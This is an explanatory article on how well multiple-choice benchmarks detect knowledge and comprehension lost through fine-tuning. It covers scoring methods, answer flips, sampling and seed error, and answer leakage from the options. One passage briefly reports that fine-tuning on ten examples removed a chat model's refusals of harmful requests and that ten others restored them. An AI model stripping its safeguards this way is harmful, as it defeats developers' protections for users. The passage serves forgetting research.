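# Can Multiple-Choice Benchmarks Detect Lost Language Understanding in Fine-Tuned Models?

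## What is a closed question, and what can fine-tuning damage?

A closed question has a fixed set of possible answers, chosen in advance by its author. It is usually multiple choice, with a handful of options and one right answer. An open-ended question has no options, so the respondent has to write an answer. Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with both kinds. Closed questions have long been the default, mostly because a program can mark them and two laboratories that run the same test in the same way should get the same score.

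Developers rely on such tests when they fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards to make it better at, say, legal work or mathematics. Fine-tuning can unintentionally damage other abilities, so a common check is to give the same multiple-choice test to the fine-tuned model and its parent, the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the scores are close, the developer concludes that the model understands language as well as it did before. But this check can miss a real loss of understanding, and the score can also drop when no understanding has been lost.

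A few benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) come up often. MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC has 7,787 grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. The main alternative to these benchmarks is the arena, in which two anonymous models answer the same open-ended prompt and a person or another model votes for the better answer. Many such votes determine each model's rating.

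Training a model on law can damage its other abilities because they are all stored in the same set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the training answers more probable, and nothing protects the weights that matter for, say, French grammar. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out one way it happens. A training step on a new fact shifts the model's internal state for that fact and for every input that resembles it. If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, these shifts point in the same direction and add up, and the model begins to favour that region even on old questions.

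### One question, four scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the earlier ones already in place. These products get very small, so evaluators add up logarithms instead. In the notation of *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), the score of option $i$ is

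$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of the option.

An example of a closed question is "Why do drops of water form on the outside of a cold glass?" The options are (A) Water seeps through the glass, (B) Vapour in the air condenses, (C) The glass sweats, and (D) Melting ice runs down it. The right answer is B. All the probabilities that follow are invented, and each word counts as one token.

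Letter scoring puts the question and the four lettered options into the prompt, ends with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose the right answer is B, but A gets 0.37 and B gets 0.33. The model is narrowly wrong, perhaps only because it leans towards the letter A. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) found such a leaning in a small model, Llama2-7b. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 41.8% to 66.4% when every right answer was moved to position A, and fell to 23.4% when every right answer was at D.

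Hybrid scoring also shows the model the options, but compares the probabilities of their full texts. Some versions keep the letters in the prompt and some drop them. Because the options are in the prompt, the model only has to start copying one, and here it is most likely to start copying B.

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator tries each option as a continuation. Suppose the words of C have probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, which multiply to 0.012, while those of B have 0.01, 0.20, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.00024. C wins by a factor of fifty. Part of that gap comes from length, since every extra word lowers the product, so evaluators usually correct for it. Averaging per word (a geometric mean) gives 0.23 for C and 0.19 for B. C still wins because "the glass sweats" is a phrase people use.

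Evaluators choose whether and how to correct for length, and that choice can change which option wins. If the last word of B had a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.25, B would win on the average, 0.24 to 0.23, but C's raw product would still be about seventeen times larger. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) gives characters and tokens as the usual units of length, while *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, divides by bytes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) adds a variant that lowers an option's score if its text is likely regardless of the question, which would count against a stock phrase like C.

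The remaining method is generation followed by answer extraction. The model writes freely, for instance "Water vapour in the warm air turns to liquid on the cold surface, so the answer is (B)", and a program searches the text for the letter. This answer is marked correct if the program finds the letter.

| Method | Options in the prompt | What the evaluator compares | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
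| Letter | yes | probability of the letter | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.09 | A, wrong |
| Hybrid | yes | average probability per word | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.61 | B, right |
| Cloze | no | average probability per word | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | C, wrong |
| Generation | yes | letter found in the written answer | – | – | – | – | B, right |

The weights are the same in every row.

Which method people use depends largely on the kind of model. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Nathan Lambert describes probability scoring as the standard for models fresh from pretraining and generation as the standard for fine-tuned ones since about 2024. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) had to use written answers for models with closed weights because their makers do not expose the probabilities. Choosing the method by model type is sensible for a leaderboard, but it makes a before-and-after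 comparison awkward when the parent is a raw pretrained model and the fine-tuned version is a chatbot, because the method changes between the two measurements.

Letter scoring is also an unreliable guide to what a chatbot would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most likely first token with the written answer in instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to carry out requests) and found that the first token "heavily misrepresents" the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU than first-token probabilities did.

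### What the method does to a comparison

Alzahrani and colleagues tested how much such choices change a leaderboard. They ran eleven open models on MMLU with changes that ought not to matter, including the order of the options, the symbols that label them and the scoring method. Models moved by up to eight places. By a count from their published accuracies, switching from letter to cloze scoring reverses the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models, and switching from letter to hybrid scoring reverses 8. Yi-6b drops from third place to eighth under cloze scoring. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise because it reduces bias toward particular letters and positions, but they concede that it is not completely robust either.

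A leaderboard mostly compares unrelated models, so none of this shows directly that a before-and-after check is unstable. Errors of method might cancel when the two models are parent and child. But the eleven models happen to include four parents together with their chat or instruction-tuned versions, and for these the published accuracies give the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, under each method:

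| Parent and fine-tuned version | Letter | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, chat | +4.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-13b, chat | +1.0 | −4.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-2-70b, chat | −4.3 | −7.9 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | −6.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

The errors do not cancel when two scores are compared. A developer who checked Llama-2-13b by letter scoring would report a slight gain, and one who used hybrid scoring would report a loss of nearly five points. The disagreement is larger for the smallest Llama pair on ARC's challenge set, where fine-tuning raised the score by 15.2 points under letter scoring (42.4% to 57.6%) and lowered it by 2.0 points under cloze scoring. Chat training more likely improved the model's handling of lettered lists than its knowledge of science, which should also have raised the cloze score, where the options are not shown. These are old and mostly small models,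 and current ones may vary less between methods, but the difference between two scores clearly depends on the scoring method as well as on the models.

### What there is to lose

"Language understanding" is a loose term, and a test could find several different kinds of damage. The plainest is loss of stored knowledge, where the model gets a fact wrong that it used to get right. Closed questions are best suited to detecting this kind. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models on legal and medical data and tracked a wide range of abilities. After instruction fine-tuning on the legal data, scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama family and 11.3% in the Gemma family, mainly because of mathematics and code. Scores in the Qwen family held steady.

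Comprehension of the question is a separate matter. A model may have the fact and misread what the question asks for, or fail to find an answer that sits in the passage it has just read. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents, some of which shared a parent, and found that scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, eight models fine-tuned for coding averaged 62.2% where their parents had averaged 95.9%. (A wrong answer there leaves open whether the reading failed or the writing did.)

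The same coding models also got worse at following instructions. Their score fell from 75.0% to 45.1% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. One of the models fine-tuned for mathematics was told to write only in lowercase. It solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R, so its answer failed.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to produce a fluent, adequate answer at all. The closest measures Thede and colleagues report are answer length and coverage of the needed content. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, length fell by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, and coverage fell by 18.5% and 14.1%, respectively. Thede and colleagues warn that not every change of this kind is harm. Shorter answers can still be adequate, and some lawyers might prefer them, but the fall in coverage is harder to excuse.

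The most severe loss is in the ability to answer in the requested language. Tang and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English, then gave them descriptions in other languages and asked for replies in the same language. The original models complied 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned models 1.9%. The fine-tuned models also tended to treat every input as food, and could answer "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate count. The original models identified queries unrelated to meals in 98.8% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned models.

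A four-option test under letter scoring would detect very little of this, because a letter has no length, coverage or style and is the same in a French answer as in an English one. Thede and colleagues give an example from a much larger model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen fine-tuned on legal data. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose by 0.4%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. The size of the loss also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Under matched training conditions, instruction fine-tuning reduced their models' performance by 12.7% on average across all abilities, while direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it by under 3%.

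### Gone, or only out of reach

None of these figures shows whether a model has lost the ability, because the score is the same if the model still has the ability but the prompt doesn't elicit it. The nutrition models may well still be able to write French. Perhaps they have only learned a strong tendency to reply in the form of their training data, which the right prompt would overcome.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran an experiment to tell the two apart. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained versions of the model saved during this training on half of the old questions and tested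 them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final version. The models could not have learned the answers to the second half from the first, so the facts must have survived.

Invented biographies are a clean but artificial setting. The same team found a similar pattern in a real chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten others restored it to about 99%. Palit and colleagues tracked facts that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Recall of these facts fell sharply as the model learned new ones. Removing a single direction from the change in each set of weights brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. But they also found a slower erosion of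 individual facts that this repair did not undo, so real and apparent loss can occur in the same model. They tested only factual recall in one pretrained model, and comprehension might behave differently.

The distinction hardly matters to a user who doesn't get an answer, but it matters a good deal for repairing the model. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work by Kotha and colleagues in which changing the prompt was enough to restore lost abilities. However, no prompt will restore a fact that the weights no longer hold.

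### How the closed check became standard

Closed questions became the normal way to test language models partly because early models could do little else. *Look at the Text* recounts that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often uninterpretable, so evaluators ranked the probabilities of the answer options instead. They usually put a few solved examples before each question (five, for MMLU) so that the model would continue the pattern. Fine-tuning later turned these models into chatbots that could answer a question without examples, but MMLU and similar benchmarks stayed in use, and it was natural to run them before and after fine-tuning.

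A prominent early case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. To test whether this had changed what the model could do, OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the LSAT to a sommelier's theory test, on the model before and after RLHF. It used generation with extraction, in which the model wrote an explanation and a program took the answer letter from it. The base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

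The conclusion is broader than the test, which left out the exams' essay questions. OpenAI did not compare the two models on those because it thought its way of collecting free answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That is a fair reason, but the essays are where a change in following instructions or in writing would have shown. OpenAI did run a blind vote on open-ended prompts, in which people preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, but the vote compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4's own base model.

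RLHF affected GPT-4 even on closed questions. Before RLHF, the probability it gave to an option on a sample of MMLU questions matched how often that option was right; afterwards the match was much worse. The average exam score stayed steady, but scores on single exams changed a lot. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam had thirty questions, so the fall was only four answers and could be due to chance.

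## How small a loss can a before-and-after score reveal?

GPT-4's average exam score stayed steady even though its score on one exam rose by thirteen points and its score on another fell by thirteen. Gains and losses can cancel in the same way within a single test. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on 512 questions from each of four other tasks. Averaged over the tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. About one answer in fourteen therefore switched between right and wrong, but the score rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

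Each such change is an answer flip. A before-and-after score shows only the difference between the number of answers gained and the number lost, not either number. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this is the wrong way to measure knowledge because facts are not interchangeable. Learning about one US president does not make up for forgetting another, especially for a user who relied on the model for the forgotten information.

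### Separating lost answers from lucky ones

Their alternative is to count the flips. Let $L$ be the share of all questions that the parent got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong, and $G$ the share that went the other way. The change in the score is then $G - L$. Take an invented test of 1,000 four-option questions, on which the parent gets 700 right and the fine-tuned model 690:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
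|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The score fell by one point, but the model lost 90 answers and gained 80.

Some of those flips are due to chance. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses again after fine-tuning, it may well be wrong. That flip doesn't reflect lost understanding, because the first answer was also a guess. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips arise this way and subtract them.

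Suppose that on every question the model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Then every wrong answer is a failed guess. Failed guesses outnumber lucky ones by $k-1$ to 1, so if the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

A purely accidental loss needs a lucky guess before fine-tuning and a wrong answer after it. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

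$$L_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

An accidental gain requires a wrong answer before and a lucky guess after, and the product of those two probabilities is the same as for an accidental loss. The correction therefore subtracts the same amount from both and does not affect the net change, unless either the gains or the losses would become negative, in which case Harmon and colleagues set that value to zero.

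In the example, the parent got 300 questions wrong, so it presumably guessed another 100 correctly. The fine-tuned model would get 31% of those 100 wrong, or 31 questions (3.1 points). That leaves 5.9 points of real loss and 4.9 points of real gain. By the same reasoning, the parent answered 600 questions correctly without guessing, and fine-tuning removed its ability to answer about a tenth of them.

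The published example of the formula contains an error, so anyone using the formula should calculate from it directly. Harmon and colleagues describe a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, and give the corrected loss as about 6%. The formula gives 8%, because a fifteenth of the questions were first answered correctly by luck and 30% of those are later answered wrong, which accounts for only two of the ten points lost. The error appears in both the October 2025 version and the 2026 conference version.

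The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses uniformly and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful. Llama2-7b chose the letter A disproportionately often, so it was not guessing uniformly, and a model that can rule out two implausible options has better than a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

The independence assumption matters more. It implies that the questions the parent had to guess at are no harder for the fine-tuned model than any others, but the two models will mostly have to guess at the same questions. If the fine-tuned model in the example still has to guess at all 400 of the parent's guessed questions, three quarters of the 100 lucky answers will become wrong, rather than 31%. Chance then explains 7.5 points of each flow, and the real loss is 1.5 points. But a fine-tuned model is a close copy of its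 parent and may repeat the same guess, right or wrong, in which case chance explains almost nothing and the loss is nearer 9 points. The figure of 5.9 is a reasonable middle estimate, but the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

Harmon and colleagues checked their correction against a second method. They ran every model at least three times, because a model that samples its words can answer differently each time, and counted only questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training. The two measures correlated strongly across subjects, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This is good evidence that the corrected figures rank models and subjects properly, but weaker evidence for their absolute size, because two measures can correlate well even when one is consistently higher.

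### How much of the fall is sampling error

A test is also only a sample of the questions that someone might have asked. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result, so the one-point fall in the example needs an error bar. Because both models answered the same questions, only the flips contribute to it. The 95% interval for the change in score is approximately

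$$(G-L) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(L+G)-(L-G)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $L$ and $G$ are the raw shares, before any correction for guessing. With 90 answers lost and 80 gained, this comes to plus or minus 2.6 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.6, so the result is not statistically significant. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, treats the 170 flips as coin tosses and asks how often a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 90 to 80. The answer is about half the time.

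A developer who kept only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples, and the interval would widen to 4.0 points either way. So it pays to save the result for every question. How small a loss the test can then detect depends on its length and on how many answers flip:

| Questions | 7% of answers flip | 17% of answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.2 points | ±8.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points | ±2.6 points |
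| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | ±0.4 points | ±0.7 points |

The first column uses roughly the flip rate from the Qwen3-4B experiment, and the second uses the rate from the invented example. A full run of MMLU can detect an overall loss of under a point. Small losses are harder to detect in a single subject, which may have only a hundred or so questions.

*The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) reports on 7-billion-parameter models that went through repeated rounds of fine-tuning on short passages of textbook prose. The parent model scored 70.86% on multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. Every model with more than one pass of this training scored 2.43 to 3.75 points lower, and each drop was significant by McNemar's test. The open-ended score, which measures how closely a model's answers match the reference text, did not reveal this loss. It rose from 0.292 to 0.506 in the version that went into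 use.

The same data are much weaker evidence of which subjects got worse. In machine learning, the subject with the most training examples, the model in use dropped from 71.3% to 67.2%, a net loss of five correct answers on 122 questions. Even if no other answers changed between right and wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and any further changes in both directions would raise it.

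A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing was lost. McNemar's test only tests for an imbalance between losses and gains, so a model that had truly lost 500 correct answers and gained 500 others would show no significant difference.

### What widely used models lost

Harmon and colleagues applied their count to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, mostly well-known open models and their parents. They used 12 public benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, which they split into almost 100 subjects, and the 2026 version adds six sets of mathematics problems without options. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and raw pretrained models saw a few solved examples first to teach them the format. Harmon and colleagues call a loss low if it is under 10% of all questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. These are some of their totals, corrected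 for guessing:

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | following instructions | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | following instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | written-out reasoning | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| s1.1 32B | a small set of reasoning examples | 3.9% | 6.2% |
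| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | reasoning about code | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 8B | mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The two instruction-tuned models would look almost unchanged on a before-and-after average. For Llama 3.1, more than a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong, but slightly more changed from wrong to right, so its overall score rose by 0.6 points.

Still, most of these losses are modest, which counts against the view that fine-tuning is usually ruinous. Harmon and colleagues class seven of the ten earlier studies they list as reporting heavy forgetting, which supports that view. But many such studies train a model on one narrow task after another, which is not how developers usually make the models people use. The corrected losses may even be too high, since the formula probably misses some lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues think training barely altered INTELLECT-2,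 a 32-billion-parameter model. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, which limits how many lucky guesses the formula could be missing, at least in a strong model.

However, selection also has an effect in the other direction, because these are models that somebody thought worth releasing. A developer who badly damages a model by fine-tuning it on company documents will not usually publish the result, and that developer most needs the check. The bottom two rows of the table show that serious losses do happen. By the same method of estimation, OpenMath2 lost more than half of its parent model's knowledge.

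The breadth of the training data seems to matter most. Models trained on mathematics or code alone lost more than models trained on a mixture, though a small amount of training on any subject did little harm. Larger models generally lost less. There was no consistent difference between training that copied worked examples and training that rewarded correct answers. Harmon and colleagues draw these conclusions by sorting existing models into groups that also differ in other ways, so the explanations are plausible but were not tested in controlled experiments.

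Losses also varied by subject. Mathematics and logic tended to improve, often by a lot, while the heaviest losses were in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 25.3% in culture and 20.6% in knowledge, but only 5.9% in science and technology. These results are weak evidence that instruction tuning wipes out cultural knowledge, because the culture category consists of just two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. The knowledge category includes a task on counting objects and a set of reading comprehension stories. Liberal arts, which draws on nineteen MMLU subjects from philosophy to European history, seems a better guide to general learning, and there the same model lost 7.6%.

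Some answers were probably counted as lost when they weren't. Harmon and colleagues found code models that put the right answer inside a Python program or gave a number when the test required a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced the worst outlier but did not change the overall pattern. They acknowledge that their measure may record a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

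Their tests also don't cover everything a user might miss if it were lost. They would barely detect the changes in robustness and default behaviour that Thede and colleagues found, so ordinary fine-tuning may leave most facts in place and still change how a model answers.

### The luck of the training run

Fine-tuning adds to the error from the questions and from guessing. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so a different seed produces a different model from the same data and settings.

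In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe discovering late in a project how large this effect can be. They work for a company in Athens and built the models they tested, so they had a stake in showing that their training did no harm, though they devote much of the paper to findings they had to withdraw. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, to fine-tune four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek before answering. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

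On a set of 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic, the Qwen parent model scored 77.2, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. Kirouane and Petrocheilos took this as a sign that their training data needed work and built five more versions of the data, but none helped. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than any single effect they had been trying to interpret, and they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated the sampling error of a test this size at plus or minus 3.4 points.

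To compare two ways of training properly, one has to train several models by each and compare the averages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs needed:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, which was 4.4 points. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of finding a real difference. For an effect of 6.3 points, the largest seen in a single comparison, the formula gives about 11 runs of each kind. It gives about 40 for 3.2 points and about 400 for a one-point fall like the invented one. Comparing against a fixed parent halves the number, but detecting a one-point fall would still take about 200 fine-tuning runs, which hardly anyone does with a large model.

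These numbers are rough. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. They measured it on only one model family and with one method. They also note that mixture-of-experts models might be unusually sensitive to the seed, and they had no ordinary model for comparison. Two of the three runs were nearly identical, so the variation looks more like an occasional bad run than steady noise. In the bad run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so format loss may account for some of its low score.

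Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that differences in accuracy between single runs at this scale "are noise". That is right for judging a training method but too strong for checking one finished model before release, because users will get that model and not the average of forty. A model made worse by an unlucky seed is still worse, so the seed doesn't matter for this check, and the paired interval from the previous example is the right one.

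On the full set of 5,156 Greek questions, the Qwen model they released scored 73.7 and its parent scored 80.6. They treat this 6.9-point fall as uninterpretable because it is smaller than the spread between seeds. But with that many questions, sampling error is at most about two points, regardless of how many answers changed, so it can't explain this particular model's lower score. The other three released models also scored below their parents, in mathematics, common sense and logic alike. Twelve falls out of twelve would be unlikely from random variation alone.

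Much of the fall was in the form of the answers. The released Qwen model left out the requested answer line on 24% of the questions. Among answers that did include it, the model scored 95.8% in mathematics and its parent 96.0%, where the full scores had been 83.3% and 92.9%. In common sense a gap of 6.6 points shrank to 4.0. (The questions that a model answers in the right form may also be the easier ones, so this comparison could flatter it.)

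Repeating the training can't remove an error that is built into the test. In an earlier round, all 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower than the parent on common sense, by 3.0 points. Unlucky seeds couldn't explain this apparent forgetting, but it disappeared when Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter as the answer. The fine-tuned models then scored 1.7 points higher than the parent, which is hardly a gain on 300 questions.

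A limit on answer length can distort the score even more. The Qwen parent writes very long reasoning, and when Kirouane and Petrocheilos allowed it 1,536 tokens, it failed to reach an answer on 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2. The fine-tuned version writes much shorter reasoning, so a comparison at the lower limit would probably have shown a huge improvement, even though training did not improve accuracy.

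Repetition supported one difference in accuracy. Six Qwen versions trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also trained on ordinary Greek conversation in a second phase averaged 66.7. A split that clear would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the versions also differed in their training data, and a comparison that allows for this is much less conclusive (p = 0.125).

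### What the accuracy score left out

The models changed a great deal even though their accuracy barely moved. The Qwen parent never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts at Greek questions. It mostly wrote English mixed with some Greek, whereas the four released models reasoned in Greek 97% to 98% of the time. One early version and its parent both scored 72.9% on the 1,000 questions, but the early version used a median of 150 words and the parent used 1,010. The shorter length was also stable across three runs that differed only in their seed, with medians between 132 and 152 words, while accuracy varied by almost eight points.

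Besides the changes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted, fine-tuning had a less welcome effect. The parent model always reasoned in English about a Greek question when told to. An early fine-tuned version of Qwen never did in 1,000 attempts, and reasoned in Greek however they phrased the instruction. The accuracy score did not reflect this. Training on matched pairs of Greek and English examples brought Qwen's compliance back up to 44.8%. With the same training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS complied 62.5% of the time, but both NVIDIA models stayed at zero.

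To look for wider damage, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran 14 general benchmarks, nine in Greek and five in English, and scored them from the probabilities the model gave to the answers, without having it write anything. GPT-OSS's average first fell by 7.3 points in Greek and 7.7 in English. They then trained it on the same data with about 2% short examples added to show how to finish with an answer in the requested form. The Greek average recovered 4.1 points, and the English average ended up 1.0 point above the parent model's. On the Greek version of Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the model regained 13.0 of the 17.7 points it had lost. A few examples of how to end an answer are unlikely to have taught the model to read Greek, so most of the comprehension that seemed lost must have survived the first training. The remaining 3.2-point drop in the Greek average could be real loss or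 chance variation from the random seed, and a single run can't show which.

On the strength of these averages, Kirouane and Petrocheilos say of their models that "nothing was forgotten". The individual benchmarks are less reassuring. The table gives the change from parent to released model, in percentage points:

| Model | Greek average | English average | MMLU (English) | HellaSwag (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
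| Qwen3.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-OSS, after format repair | −3.2 | +1.0 | −5.0 | +11.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | +3.8 | −2.0 | −9.4 | +5.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | +1.7 | −1.1 | −6.1 | +3.2 |

All four models got worse at the academic questions of MMLU and better at the everyday scenes of HellaSwag. Averaging over benchmarks cancels out these changes, just as averaging over questions cancels out flips. On average, GPT-OSS appears to have gained a point in English, although it lost five points on MMLU and ten on the Greek version. Nemotron Nano, whose Greek average improved the most, had the largest fall on the English MMLU.

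## Can a model pick the right option without understanding the question?

All four Greek-reasoning models improved on HellaSwag, which is one of the easiest benchmarks to answer without the question. A small classifier that sees only the four endings, without the scene they should continue, can learn to pick the right one 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could therefore score well on HellaSwag without understanding the scene, although that doesn't mean models usually do.

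### How options give the answer away

The 87% comes from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who also published some of the cues they found. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell are missing from a bacterial one. Nine of the ten options list three parts, and the right one lists six. In a chemistry question about entropy, nine options end in the unit J/K, and the right answer is 0, with no unit.

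Such cues often come from how people build a test. In HellaSwag, people wrote the true endings and a language model wrote the false ones. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) connects this inconsistency with HellaSwag's unusually high scores from the options alone. A classifier may only have to tell human writing from machine writing.

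A model can also rule out options that are false whatever the question is, such as a claim that spiders eat grass. Or it can work backwards from the options. Suppose the question is which whole number solves $x^3 - 4x = 15$, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model can try each one and find that 3 works, even if it couldn't solve the equation without them.

Options make the task easier even when they contain no careless clue. To choose, a model only has to find some difference that puts the right answer ahead of a few wrong ones, and one of the options is guaranteed to be right. To produce an answer, it has to find a right one among all the texts it could write. Chandak and colleagues compare choosing and producing an answer with checking one. Anyone who can reliably check a proposed answer can also choose, by checking every option, but someone who can choose may be unable to check a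 single answer on its own. If a question has only one right answer, producing it is at least as hard as checking it, because whoever can produce it can compare it with any proposal. If there are many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. In Chandak and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 models of about 8 billion parameters already looked close to the ceiling with options, while the largest, with 32 billion, got only about 60% right without them.

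### What a classifier learns from the options alone

To measure how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set if it had one and on half of the test set otherwise, then scored it on items it had not been trained on. The last column below applies Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses to the published accuracies, to estimate the share of questions whose options revealed the answer.

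| Benchmark | Options | Guessing | Accuracy without the question | After removing lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the classifier received neither the images nor the questions. DeBERTa, a much older and smaller model, did about as well on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU, but learned nothing from the datasets with ten options.

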